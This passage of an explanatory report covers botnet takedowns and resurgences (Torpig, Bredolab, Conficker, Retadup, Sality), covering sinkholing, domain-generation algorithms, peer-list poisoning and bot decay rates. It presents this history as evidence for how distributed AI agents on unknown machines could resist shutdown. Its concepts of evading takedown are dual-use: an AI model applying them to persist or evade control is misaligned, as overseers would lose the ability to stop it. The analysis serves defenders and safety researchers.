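# Botnet takedowns and resurgence, and what they show about stopping distributed AI agents

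## What is a botnet, and what does a takedown try to achieve?

A botnet is a group of infected computers that take instructions from someone other than their owners. Each computer is a bot, and the person or group in control is the operator. Criminals use botnets, or rent them out, to send spam, steal bank passwords and force websites offline. For more than twenty years, police forces, companies and researchers have tried to shut botnets down in coordinated actions called takedowns. Some botnets disappeared afterwards, and others came back within days or months. That history is also relevant to a newer problem: how anyone would stop a large number of AI agents (AI models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) if they were running on machines that nobody has a list of.

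The word "bot", short for robot, originally had no criminal meaning. *Botnets* (Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder, 2011), a survey for the EU's network security agency ENISA, traces it to helper programs in early internet chat rooms, which ran simple games and answered commands. People then wrote malicious versions to attack other chat users or whole servers, and profit became the main motive only later.

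### From infection to profit

Malicious software, or malware, reaches a machine in several ways. A virus copies itself into a file and spreads when somebody shares that file. A worm spreads on its own by searching the network for vulnerable computers and copying itself to them. The Morris worm of 1988 infected around 6,000 machines, probably a tenth of the internet at the time. Many botnets, however, grow through malware that doesn't copy itself.

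*Your Botnet is My Botnet*, by Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, describes in detail, for example, Torpig, a botnet built to steal financial data. In 2009, an infection began when someone visited an ordinary website with poor security. Criminals had altered the page so that the visitor's browser fetched a script from their server, and the script tried to exploit several flaws in the browser and its add-ons. If one attempt worked, the machine downloaded and ran an installer for a program named Mebroot. Mebroot overwrote the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts, so after the next reboot it was running before most antivirus tools could detect it.

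Mebroot was in effect a loader, malware whose main job is to install other malware, and did no harm by itself. It contacted its own server, fetched the three modules that made up Torpig, and checked back every two hours for updates. Torpig then ran inside the browser, the e-mail program and some thirty other applications, copied passwords and card numbers as the owner used them, and uploaded the stolen data every twenty minutes. When the owner opened a bank's login page, Torpig could also insert a fake form asking for more details, while the address bar still showed the bank's real address.

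In ten days the bots sent in the credentials of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions, along with 1,660 card numbers. This data was worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million on the black market at the time, a wide range mostly because the prices were poorly known. Operators also make money from spam, fake clicks on advertisements, extortion by threatening to flood a website with traffic, and installing other people's malware for a fee per installation.

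Bredolab, a loader botnet whose servers were mostly in the Netherlands, made money by charging customers for each installation of their malware. It spread through infected websites and through e-mails that posed as messages from Facebook, UPS or Western Union (Softpedia, 2010). De Graaf, Shosha and Gladyshev describe its order system in *BREDOLAB*. Customers uploaded malware through a web panel and chose how many computers should receive it, and the system also tracked unpaid bills. Investigators later recovered 331 malware files from the database, including spam programs, banking malware and fake antivirus products.

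A botnet depends on a command channel, the route by which instructions reach the bots. In the simplest design, every bot connects to a handful of central servers. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass instructions to one another, so there is no central server to seize. A central server with a fixed address is easy to block, so Torpig used a domain generation algorithm, code that computes new web addresses from the date. Each bot computed a name for the current week and tried it with .com, .net and .biz endings. If none answered properly, it tried a name computed for the day, then a few addresses stored in its settings. To keep control, the operators needed to own only one address that the bots would reach before any owned by someone else.

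The scheme was weak because every bot computed the same list of domain names in the same order, and Torpig's operators rarely registered names far in advance. Anyone who had worked out the algorithm could buy a name first. Stone-Gross and his colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, bought the .com and .net names for three weeks starting on 25 January 2009 and pointed them to their own server. This kind of server is called a sinkhole. Bots connect to it instead of to the criminals, so defenders can count the bots and keep criminal instructions from reaching them. The sinkhole had to give the replies that the bots expected, or they would have moved on to the .biz names, which the criminals already owned.

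It worked for ten days. On 4 February the criminals used Mebroot, whose separate command channel nobody had interfered with, to send out a new version of Torpig with a different algorithm.

### What a botnet needs in order to come back

Whether a botnet persists or regrows depends on its infected machines, its command channel, the people who hold its code, and the supply of vulnerable machines, but not all four have to survive. If the infected machines remain and somebody builds a new channel to them, the old botnet works again. If every bot is gone but somebody still has the code and there are still machines to infect, that person can build another botnet. A worm can keep spreading without people for as long as it finds new machines to infect, though there may be nobody able to use the machines it infects.

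Most takedowns remove only one or two of the four.

| Action | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing command servers | A central command channel, if no server escapes | Infected machines, people with the code, vulnerable machines |
| Sinkholing web addresses | The command channel, while defenders hold the right addresses | Infected machines, people with the code, vulnerable machines |
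| Cleaning infected machines | The infections that defenders can reach | People with the code, and the weakness that let the malware in, unless somebody repairs it |
| Arresting operators | Some of the people with the code | Infected machines, vulnerable machines, anyone else with a copy |
| Repairing software flaws | Part of the supply of vulnerable machines | Existing infections, the command channel, people with the code |

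Torpig shows how separate these are. While the researchers held its command channel, another 49,294 machines joined the botnet because booby-trapped web pages were still infecting visitors' computers. The researchers could have told the bots to uninstall the malware. In *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011) explain that they chose not to because the effects on strangers' computers were unpredictable and they had resolved to leave no user worse off. Their earlier paper gave a similar reason for not sending the bots even a blank settings file, which was that one of the machines might be a server in a hospital. By November 2009, roughly 50,000 infected machines were online at once, about as many as during the takeover.

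The Dutch police went further with Bredolab. On 25 October 2010 they took over its control panel, using a login cookie captured through a wiretap, and stopped the distribution of malware. They then sent every reachable bot a program that opened a browser window warning the computer's owner. After a few days they cut the servers off. The operation covered 143 command servers, but Martin (2010), in *Anti-botnet operations*, called it a partial success because a couple of command nodes were still active. Plohmann and his co-authors advise against a takedown that doesn't cover the whole command infrastructure. One surviving server may be enough for the operator to regain control and harden the botnet against the next attempt.

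### Five results that reports confuse

The police announced that they had shut down the Bredolab botnet. "Shut down" can mean at least five things, and the evidence on whether they succeeded differs for each.

The takedown mostly ended the operator's control of the botnet. According to the police account in eWEEK's *Bredolab Botnet Suspect Busted in Takedown*, the suspect tried several times to retake the botnet but failed. He then attacked the hosting company with 220,000 infected computers, until three servers he was using in Paris went offline. So he had lost the main command channel but evidently still controlled many machines by some other route.

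Armenian police arrested the suspect at Yerevan airport, and he received a four-year sentence. The wiretap had made him easy to identify because he ran the botnet and read his own Facebook page over the same private connection.

*Cleanup*, the removal of malware from infected machines, is much harder to credit to the takedown. The police warning received more than 300,000 views, but it did not itself remove the malware, and nobody counted how many owners acted on it.

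One aim of a takedown is to reduce harm for a time, and reports conflict on whether the Bredolab takedown did so. *Bredolab Down but Far from Out After Botnet Takedown* (Prince, 2010) reported that two days after the raid, the security company Symantec was still seeing e-mails that carried Bredolab, and researchers at Fortinet had found a new variant. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that comments on internet policy, claimed that within days other criminals had set up new command servers and regained contact with the bots, but it did not say how many. A news report quoted in Microsoft's *Bredolab botnet infiltrated* said the botnet had not completely dissolved but was unlikely to recover. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because the loader and its control panel had been on sale to other criminals, as Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company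 Kaspersky, pointed out. Other operators' networks could therefore have kept running after one operator's network fell.

*Eradication* means that no working copy remains and the population cannot regrow. The Bredolab takedown did not achieve this. De Graaf and colleagues, one of whom worked for the Dutch police unit that ran the operation, later wrote that Bredolab and its variants were still widespread.

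None of these results implies another. The Torpig researchers took control of the botnet from its operators for ten days, but nobody was arrested and no machines were cleaned. So a press release that reports a seizure and an arrest is weak evidence about what happened to the bots.

### Why botnet sizes are uncertain

Bot counts from before and after a takedown would help show whether it worked. Bredolab was widely reported to have about 30 million bots. Krebs on Security (2010) gave that figure and said the network infected an estimated 3 million more computers each month.

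The Internet Governance Project's commentator thought the police figure of 30 million was too high. Microsoft's security software, then running on over 600 million Windows machines, had detected at most 1.5 million Bredolab infections between the start of 2009 and the shutdown. He doubled that to allow for machines the software didn't cover, which gave 3 million, a tenth of the police figure. He suspected that the police had seen 3 million internet addresses contact the servers in one month and multiplied by the ten months in which the botnet was at full strength. Nobody has confirmed this, and his doubling was also a guess.

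His main evidence was the Torpig study. In most botnets, outside observers can count only internet addresses, but each Torpig bot also sent an identifier derived from its hard disk, so the researchers could count machines as well. In ten days they saw 1,247,642 addresses and 182,800 machines, or almost seven addresses per machine.

The reason is that many internet providers lend a customer an address and replace it after a while. One infected machine went through 694 addresses in the ten days. The effect differs greatly between countries, because providers follow different policies:

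| Country | Addresses | Machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |

By addresses, Germany had twice as many infections as the United States. By machines it had fewer than half as many.

The error also grows with time. Three quarters of the Torpig machines appeared within 48 hours, while new addresses kept arriving at a steady rate of about 4,700 an hour. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, by Böck, Levin and colleagues, gives a formula for this growth. If a machine keeps each address for a time d, the expected number of addresses seen per machine over a time T is 1 + T/d. With a new address every day, that gives 11 addresses in ten days, not far from the German figure, and 31 in a month. The paper also tests the usual counting methods on a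 set of measuring devices whose true number was known. Counting addresses gave a total 14 percent too high over one day and about five times too high over 28 days. The paper's own method, which corrects for how each network reassigns addresses, gave a total 9 percent too low over 28 days.

Shared addresses, by contrast, make a botnet look smaller than it is. Several machines in a home or office often share one public address, and in one subset of the Torpig data 9,336 bots used 2,753 addresses. Böck and his co-authors know of no way to count machines that share an address when the bots carry no identifiers.

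A botnet's size can mean its footprint, which is every machine it has ever infected, or its live population, which is the number of machines that can receive instructions at a given moment. Torpig's footprint over the ten days was about 182,900 machines, but only about 49,000 were online at once. Counting addresses over a short period estimates the live population fairly well. Over a single hour, the number of Torpig addresses was within about 1.3 percent of the number of machines. Comparing hourly counts from before and after a takedown is therefore much more informative than comparing two totals gathered over months.

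The 30 million figure for Bredolab is probably a loose, inflated estimate of infections over the botnet's whole life. Threatpost's *Bredolab* reported more than three million machines at the botnet's height and 30 million infections in all. De Graaf and his co-authors put the size at "at least" three million. They report that a wiretap on one command server showed over a million addresses in a month, and that a database table with 3,283,644 entries for infected bots contained only 477,282 different addresses. They warn that the table may have missed bots that had no task at the time. A lifetime total of about three million machines fits this evidence better than 30 million, but the evidence is too weak to treat three million as a measurement.

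Inflated figures can benefit the people who publish them. A companion paper by Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder (2011), also titled *Botnets*, lists Bredolab's 30 million among the numbers that caught the media's attention, and notes that large numbers help to attract funding. In a slide, Udo Helmbrecht, then ENISA's director, described a conference where the reported size of the Storm botnet grew from hundreds of thousands of machines to "tens of millions" over three talks, as each speaker cited the one before. The Internet Governance Project argued that exaggeration can also discourage cleanup, since an internet provider may try to clean up three million infections but give up on thirty million. Size is also a poor measure of the damage a botnet can do, because most attacks that flood a website with traffic involve only hundreds of machines, according to Plohmann and colleagues.

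## Why did Conficker survive after its operators lost control?

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and spread to millions of them. Within about five months, a coalition of companies and researchers had cut most of those computers off from the operators, who seem to have abandoned the botnet soon afterwards. The worm stayed on the machines and kept copying itself to new ones, and perhaps half a million computers were still infected in 2019. Researchers logged the decline for years, so Conficker is unusually good evidence of how long a botnet lasts when nobody is running it.

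### How the worm spread

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw in a Windows networking service. The flaw let an attacker run code on a vulnerable computer, without a password, by sending a message that overran the memory set aside for it. Conficker, which used this flaw to copy itself from one computer to the next, appeared four weeks later, on 21 November.

*Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) records the first hours of the outbreak. A network telescope is a large block of mostly unused internet addresses, so most of the traffic it receives comes from malware looking for victims. Before the outbreak, between 1,000 and 2,000 addresses an hour probed the telescope on the port that Conficker used. By the late afternoon of 21 November (UTC), the figure was 114,911. The worm spread this quickly even though its random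 search could reach only a quarter of all internet addresses, a limit probably caused by a programming mistake.

The patch closed this route, but about 30 percent of Windows computers still didn't have it in January 2009, according to an estimate quoted in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). That review, written for the US Department of Homeland Security, was based on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm. By then there was also a second version, Conficker B, which could infect even patched computers through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. It also turned off Windows updates and common antivirus programs, and blocked security companies' websites.

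### One domain against 250

Like Torpig, Conficker used a domain generation algorithm, but its list of domains was much longer. Every day each bot computed 250 new domain names under five endings, such as .com and .org (eight in version B), and tried to contact them for instructions. Defenders had to hold all 250 every day, because the operators needed to register only one.

Even if defenders secured each name with 99.9 percent reliability, and their mistakes were independent, their chance of securing all 250 names on a given day would be 0.999^250, or about 78 percent. The operators would find an open name on more than one day in five. To have a 90 percent chance of securing all 91,250 names in a year, defenders could miss only about one name in 870,000 on average.

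Money was a problem as well. In November 2008 the security company FireEye registered domains before the operators of Srizbi, a large spam botnet, could do so. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer pay for the names, and the operators took their botnet back.

In addition, Conficker's bots ran new code only if it carried the operators' cryptographic signature, and presumably only the operators had the key needed to sign it. Anyone who registered one of Conficker's domains could count the bots that contacted it, but couldn't give them orders. The Dutch police had sent Bredolab's bots a program that warned the infected computers' owners. Conficker's opponents couldn't have done the same, even if the law had allowed it.

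### The Conficker Working Group

By January 2009, a company named Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker domains a day, at first with its own money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how this became an international effort. Piscitello worked for ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain name system. Each top-level domain, such as .biz, has a registry that keeps the master list of names under it and can block anyone from registering a particular name. Neustar, the registry for .biz, thought it unreasonable to leave the work to one person at Support Intelligence and asked ICANN for help.

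On 3 February, ICANN's managers met Microsoft, an FBI representative, security researchers and the main registries in Atlanta. The registries for .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the domain names directly. ICANN waived its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before, and its staff took on coordinating with the national registries. China's registry, whose cooperation the group had worried about, agreed quickly.

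The coalition, which later named itself the Conficker Working Group, went public on 12 February. By then it had secured every Conficker domain for the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 that day for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's authors. The group eventually had 30 member organisations, including antivirus companies that normally compete with one another. Georgia Tech, which the companies regarded as neutral, stored the sinkhole data. Most of the people involved were volunteers with other jobs, and nobody had the authority to assign them tasks.

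The group's daily work included checking generated domain names that already had owners. The algorithm sometimes produced the address of a real website, which millions of bots would then try to contact on the same day. Southwest Airlines owned one such address, which the bots were due to contact on 13 March, and redirected it to one of the group's sinkholes beforehand.

### From 250 names a day to 50,000

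The operators soon responded with Conficker C, which researchers identified in late February. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 top-level domains, most of them national. The group now needed help from more than a hundred registries, which had very different resources and were subject to different laws. Some refused to block anything without a court order, and because the list changed every day, even a one-day wait could leave a gap. Piscitello concluded that blocking names at the registries does not scale, because the operators can lengthen the list far more easily than defenders can secure it.

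The longer list also made it harder for the operators to reach their bots, because each bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names. If a bot picked its 500 at random, one open name would reach about 1 percent of the bots that day, and the operators would need about 69 open names to reach half of them. Some members of the group suspected that the list was a decoy meant to exhaust them. They were more worried about another new feature of Conficker C, a peer-to-peer channel that could spread signed updates without any domain.

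On 10 and 17 March, while the group was recruiting registries, it failed to secure some domains on the old, shorter list. The Rendon Group's review puts the total at two in one passage and three in another. Most of the blame fell on human error, such as mistakes in generating the lists. Some bots fetched Conficker C through these gaps. Others had already upgraded on 5 March, so the gaps can't account for all of the nearly one million machines that moved to the new version. The group had by then been securing at least 250 names a day for about six weeks, so two or three misses amount to roughly one error in several thousand names. The operators got in even though this record was considerably better than the 99.9 percent in the example above.

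Nothing happened on 1 April, the day the press had expected an attack. A week later, the operators used the peer-to-peer channel to install a spam program and a fake antivirus product on the Conficker C machines. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that close to a million people bought the fake product for $50 to $100 each. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fraud, but it isn't clear that any of them wrote the worm.

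This was the last known thing the operators did with Conficker. They had lost control only of versions A and B, which made up most of the botnet, and could probably still reach the machines that ran version C. It is uncertain why they stopped. They may have feared the attention, or waited for a buyer who never came.

### Why the machines stayed infected

Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the Conficker Working Group had succeeded in keeping the botnet from its author. But those who considered cleaning up infected computers a goal described that effort with phrases such as "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". One member said the working group should never have taken on cleanup because it was impossible.

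At the start, some members saw blocking the domains as a way to gain time until Microsoft and the antivirus companies had delivered the patch and the removal tools. But the machines that most needed these tools were the least likely to get them. Microsoft added Conficker to its removal tool on 11 January 2009, but most people received the tool through automatic updates, which the worm turned off. Many owners had not been installing updates even before the infection. They also had little reason to suspect anything, because Conficker used too little of a computer's capacity to slow it down noticeably.

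Cleaned machines also caught the worm again. Patrick Runald, a researcher at the security company Websense who took part in several cleanups, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Thoughts from a security researcher on Conficker* that one infected USB stick or shared folder could bring the worm back, even on a network where every computer had the patch. He found it best to turn off the whole network and clean the computers one at a time, which few organisations want to do. In hospitals, computers attached to medical equipment caught the worm again from USB devices after staff had cleaned them.

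Comparing the versions suggests how much this continued spreading mattered. Versions A and B copied themselves to new machines, but version C could not, as SecurityFocus' *Conficker data highlights infected networks* (2009) explains. The number of addresses with version C fell by about 3 percent a week, from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. Over the same year, the number with versions A and B grew to around six million. The machines that upgraded to C may have differed from the rest in other ways, but A and B would probably also have shrunk from early 2009 if they had been unable to spread.

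### Six years of sinkhole data

The Working Group's sinkholes kept recording the bots that contacted them, which let Asghari and his co-authors at Delft University of Technology measure how quickly a botnet disappears without its operators. The logs run from February 2009 to September 2014. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of the Dutch anti-botnet centre, points out that the sinkhole domains host no content, so hardly anything except a bot would try to contact them. The logs therefore contain far fewer false positives than, for example, records of who sends spam.

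The team analysed 62 countries, namely the members of the OECD and the EU and others with many infections. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind one shared address, and Malaysia, where the counts fluctuated for months at a time, probably because of national filtering. To limit the error from changing addresses, they counted unique addresses per hour and averaged the counts. This misses computers that are turned off, but the same undercount applies every year, so it has little effect on the estimated rate of decline. They also removed sudden drops from when the sinkholes were offline, and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

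They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country. Up to the peak, at time t_P, the number of bots follows logistic growth, which is fast at first and levels off as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines:

bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint of the growth. After the peak, the number falls by a constant proportion each week:

bots(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P))

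H is the height of the peak and γ is the weekly decay rate. The team also tried standard epidemic models but rejected them because they rest on assumptions that rarely hold for six years, and because very different parameter values sometimes fitted the data equally well. The simpler curve fitted closely, with an R² of at least 0.95 in every country (1 would be a perfect fit).

In most countries, the number of bots peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the Working Group began blocking domains. The worm seems to have run out of new machines to infect, as no patch or arrest explains the timing. The number of bots then fell at a median decay rate of 0.009 a week, or 37 percent a year. The decline ranged from about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries to more than 50 percent in the fastest.

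### Did national cleanup centres help?

Several governments had hoped to speed up cleanup with national anti-botnet centres. Germany's, which opened in 2010, identifies customers with infected computers, has their internet providers notify them, and offers free removal tools and a call centre. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had comparable schemes. If the schemes worked, Conficker should have disappeared faster in these countries than elsewhere.

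Asghari and colleagues found no sign of this. They compared the decay rates of the two groups of countries with a rank-sum test, which gave a p-value of 0.54. If the centres had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 54 percent of the time. The centres worked mainly with internet providers, and in 2010 between 64 and 89 percent of the bots in these countries were on the networks of consumer internet providers, so the result can't be explained by most bots being on company or university networks. Staff in Germany and the Netherlands confirmed that they had passed the Conficker data on. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer took orders from anyone.

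The result is weaker evidence against such centres than it sounds. One side of the comparison had only about six countries, so the test could have detected only a large effect. The comparison group also included some cleanup programmes, because two North American providers told the team that they notified infected customers on their own initiative. Both providers had relatively low peaks, although some of those customers ignored repeated notices and others caught the worm again. The German centre's staff also said that much of the country's response to Conficker took place before the centre opened. And Conficker is a poor test of what providers would do about a dangerous botnet, because everyone regards it as harmless. Finland has had a national notification and cleanup system since 2005 and has kept its infection rates low for years, though many other things about Finland could explain that.

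The decay rate of 37 percent a year measures net change, so each new infection offsets a machine that was cleaned. Owners may therefore have been cleaning their machines faster than the rate suggests. But if more providers put their customers behind shared addresses during these years, the count would have dropped without anyone removing the worm.

Machines infected with Conficker were probably still a risk after its operators lost control, even if providers assumed they were harmless. The team compared the Conficker logs with those from GameOver Zeus, a botnet that was then still a serious threat. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15 percent of the addresses with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker logs. Shared and changing addresses can inflate this figure, and comparing the logs day by day lowers it to 6 percent. Even that is high, given that each botnet had infected only a small fraction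 of all subscribers. A machine that still has Conficker years after the patch is probably vulnerable to other malware too.

Countries did differ in how many machines caught Conficker in the first place. Hourly counts of infected machines peaked at anywhere from 0.01 percent to over 1 percent of a country's broadband subscribers. Part of the difference came from how many people used Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable versions. After correcting for this, the team ran a regression on the rate of software piracy and an index of how developed a country's information technology is. Countries with high piracy (one standard deviation above the mean) had 5.5 times as many bots per XP or Vista user at the peak as countries with low piracy (one standard deviation below) and the same technology index. Low technological development was associated with 2.2 times as many. Together the two factors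 accounted for 78 percent of the variation.

The link with piracy may exist because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable their copy. Microsoft offered them security updates, but these help only if users accept them. However, these are correlations between countries, and piracy is also correlated with lower incomes and many other factors. They also concern the height of the peak, not the speed of cleanup. Belarus had a peak well above the median, but its botnet shrank faster than any other country's.

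### How long would the last bots take to disappear?

At a decay rate γ of 0.009 a week, the number of bots in an abandoned worm would halve every 77 weeks (ln 2 / γ). Shrinking from one million bots to one would take about 20 halvings, or 1,535 weeks (ln(1,000,000) / γ), which is about 30 years.

| Weekly decay rate | Decline per year | Half-life | Time from one million bots to one |
|---|---|---|---|
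| 0.005 (slow countries) | 23% | 139 weeks | 53 years |
| 0.009 (median) | 37% | 77 weeks | 30 years |
| 0.0133 (fast countries) | 50% | 52 weeks | 20 years |

The starting number matters little. At the median rate, a botnet of ten million would take only about five years longer to shrink to the same size than a botnet of one million.

Thirty years is probably still too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the botnet keeps shrinking at the same rate. The average rate falls over time because the bots that are easiest to remove disappear first. Suppose that 900,000 of a million bots belong to fairly attentive owners and have a half-life of one year, while the other 100,000 are neglected and have a half-life of five years. If the whole botnet kept shrinking at its initial rate, about 1,700 bots would be left after ten years. Instead there would be almost 26,000, nearly all of them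 from the neglected group.

In many countries, Conficker shrank more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista between 2011 and 2013, which suggests that people with infected computers were slower than the average user to upgrade or replace them. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* describes a law firm whose IT administrator traced poor internet telephone connections to old Windows XP machines on the conference-room network that still had the worm.

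Later counts are consistent with this. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports over 700,000 infected addresses in about 2015, almost seven years after the worm first appeared. In PC Authority's *Forgotten Conficker worm resurfaces to infect systems with WannaCry* (2017), Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who had led the Working Group, put the number at around 600,000. The latest estimate seems to be as many as 500,000 computers, from Bekker's *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (2019). The table compares these figures with those predicted by a decay rate of 0.009, starting from the roughly one million infected machines of September 2014.

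| Date | Reported | Predicted at 0.009 a week |
|---|---|---|
| About late 2015 | Over 700,000 | 600,000 |
| May 2017 | About 600,000 | 290,000 |
| July 2019 | Up to 500,000 | 100,000 |

I would not lean on any single row, since 

the sources count different things (addresses in one case, computers in another) and the median country's rate need not match the rate for the world as a whole. But the gap grows with time, as one would expect if the remaining machines were the hard ones. Joffe offered a second reason, which is that new machines were still catching the worm as old ones went out of service. He said that the number had been roughly constant for at least five years. That is hard to square with the decline in the sinkhole data up to 2014, though it may describe the later years well enough. If new infections ever fully balance removals, the worm doesn't die out at all.

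### Holding the domains for decades

Somebody has to keep blocking the domains as long as infected machines remain. Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, warned in 2009 that if the companies lost interest and stopped registering the domains, the operators could start using the botnet again. By the time of The Rendon Group's review, some national registries had said they would no longer block the names for Conficker C. The work also left people less time for other threats. One member thought Zeus, a family of malware that steals banking passwords, had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker.

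Criminals can revive a worm when control of its domains lapses, as happened with another worm, Retadup. In 2019, French police took over its command servers and used them to remove the worm from more than 850,000 machines. Copies survived on USB sticks and on computers that were offline. According to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026), unknown criminals re-registered the old command domains in 2024 and set up new servers there. When somebody plugs in an infected stick, the worm now contacts one of those domains and receives a command to download CoffeeLoader, a modern loader that can install password stealers or ransomware. Kaspersky's products blocked about 15,000 Retadup attacks between January and September 2026.

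Strangers would find it harder to do this with Conficker, because its bots check for the original operators' signature. But a stranger who holds one of the domains can see which machines contact it, and those machines are probably unpatched. Joffe claimed that criminals used Conficker domains this way in 2017 to find targets for WannaCry, a ransomware worm, though he said the overlap between the two infections might be accidental. He saw no evidence that anyone had reactivated Conficker itself.

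## How can a botnet with no central server be cut off?

Conficker's last known update reached its bots through a peer-to-peer channel, so blocking domains could not stop it. Some botnets use such a channel for all their instructions. Defenders have cut off several of these botnets by joining their networks and replacing the addresses that the bots use to find one another. The main recent case is Sality, which dates from 2003. CrowdStrike, a US security company, and authorities in four countries acted against it on 31 August 2026.

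### How peer lists hold a botnet together

Every bot in a peer-to-peer botnet keeps a peer list, which holds the addresses of other bots. It regularly contacts some of them to check for anything new and swap addresses. The operator only has to give an instruction to a few bots, which pass it on to the others. *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies* (Yen and Reiter, 2012) describes how this worked in Waledac, a botnet from late 2008. A Waledac bot started with 200 built-in addresses and could store 500. In each exchange, it sent 99 of them, plus its own, to a randomly chosen bot and got a similar list back. When its list was full, it kept the 500 most recently active addresses.

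Many infected computers are behind a router or firewall that rejects connections from outside, so they can connect to other bots only by starting the connection themselves. *SoK*, a study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues of the eleven peer-to-peer botnets active in late 2012, estimated that 60 to 87 percent of the bots it listed were in this position. The network depends on the minority that can be reached from outside, called super peers in Sality.

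Shutting down individual machines does little to a botnet with no central server. Suppose each bot has working addresses for 20 others, and defenders shut down half of all listed machines at random. A given bot has about a one in a million chance of losing all its contacts (0.5^20). Even if defenders shut down nine tenths of the machines, only about 12 percent of the remaining bots would lose every contact (0.9^20). This calculation is simplified. A bot with one live contact may still belong to a small group cut off from the rest, but bots also replace dead addresses with new ones from their neighbours, which repairs the network between removals. Europol, the EU's police agency, said of Sality in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that disrupting parts of a decentralised botnet doesn't necessarily bring down the whole.

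### Which machines would defenders have to remove?

Removing the best-connected bots first should damage a botnet more than removing bots at random, and researchers recommended it based on earlier network models. Yen and Reiter found that the benefit depends on assortativity, the tendency of well-connected bots to link to one another, which those models did not include.

They define it as a correlation. Pick a link at random and count how many other links the bot at each end has. The assortativity γ is the correlation between these two numbers:

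γ = (1/σ_q²) · Σ_{j,k} jk (e_{jk} − q_j q_k)

Here e_{jk} is the probability that a link joins a bot with j other links to one with k other links, q_k is the probability that a bot at the end of a random link has k other links, and σ_q² is the variance of the distribution q_k. If bots link up regardless of how well connected they are, e_{jk} equals q_j q_k and γ is zero.

The two researchers simulated networks of 5,000 bots, in which a few bots had very many links and most had few, with assortativities from 0.04 to 0.87. They removed between 2 and 10 percent of the bots, then measured the share of bots in the largest group that was still connected, which is the most an operator could command. They also measured how efficiently messages travelled by averaging 1/d over all pairs of bots, where d is the number of steps between them. A pair with no route counts as zero.

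Removing the best-connected bots lengthened the routes between bots much less in assortative networks, where bots link mostly to others with a similar number of connections. The best-connected bots in these networks formed one cluster, and few of the poorly connected bots relied on it. Moderately assortative networks also kept a larger group of bots connected. That group's size advantage shrank above an assortativity of about 0.6, because too few bots bridged the clusters.

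They then looked for strategies that would work better:

| Bots removed first | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|
| Random bots | Much less damage than removing hubs |
| Bots with the most links | Strong effect at low assortativity, weaker at high |
| Bots whose loss splits their neighbourhood into the most pieces | Best at shrinking the largest connected group |
| Fairly well-connected bots whose neighbours have few links to each other | Best at lengthening routes, and the hardest to recover from |

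The last strategy uses the clustering coefficient, which is the number of links among a bot's neighbours divided by the number possible. Five neighbours form ten pairs, so if four of those pairs are linked, the coefficient is 0.4. A low value suggests that the bot is a bridge, and removing it may disconnect its neighbours from each other.

Assortative networks also recovered better. In the simulation, each bot could replace a lost neighbour with another bot within a few steps. After losing a random 2 percent of their bots, some networks had shorter routes than before the takedown.

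The assortativity of real botnets is uncertain. Yen and Reiter simulated Waledac's peer exchanges and found an average assortativity of 0.39, higher than in social networks. They also measured values between 0.48 and 0.84 in traffic from Storm, an earlier botnet. However, that traffic came from only 13 bots on one local network, and sharing a network may have made them communicate with each other more than usual.

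The results are discouraging for defenders. According to the published graphs, removing 10 percent of the bots with either strategy still left more than 80 percent of the network in the largest connected group. In a botnet of a million machines, removing that many would mean finding and disconnecting 100,000 well-chosen computers, in many countries, faster than the others could repair their lists.

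### Replacing addresses instead of machines

Rossow and colleagues describe a botnet as a set of machines and links, where a link from u to v means that v is on u's peer list. Defenders can change these links without shutting down any machines by deleting addresses from the lists and inserting others, a technique called peer-list manipulation or peer-list poisoning. If they replace every address on a bot's list with the address of a sinkhole, the bot is isolated, though its malware still works.

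A botnet with no central server can be cut off because its bots have to cooperate with machines they can't reliably identify. Secure identity checks would require a central authority to certify each machine, and the botnet was designed to work without one. A defender who has worked out the protocol can therefore write a program that joins the network as an ordinary peer.

Sality's bots checked a cryptographic signature on the malware they received, much as Conficker's did, so an outsider couldn't make them install anything. However, the addresses on the bots' peer lists were unsigned.

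The method isn't easy, however. Rossow and colleagues tested attacks on the botnets of their day and found that some resisted well. Sality scored its peers by reputation, which made it much harder to insert new ones. The peer-to-peer version of Zeus automatically blacklisted sinkholes that contacted its bots too aggressively. Several botnets could also recover from an initially successful attack because their bots had a backup channel for finding the operator again.

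### Sality before the takedown

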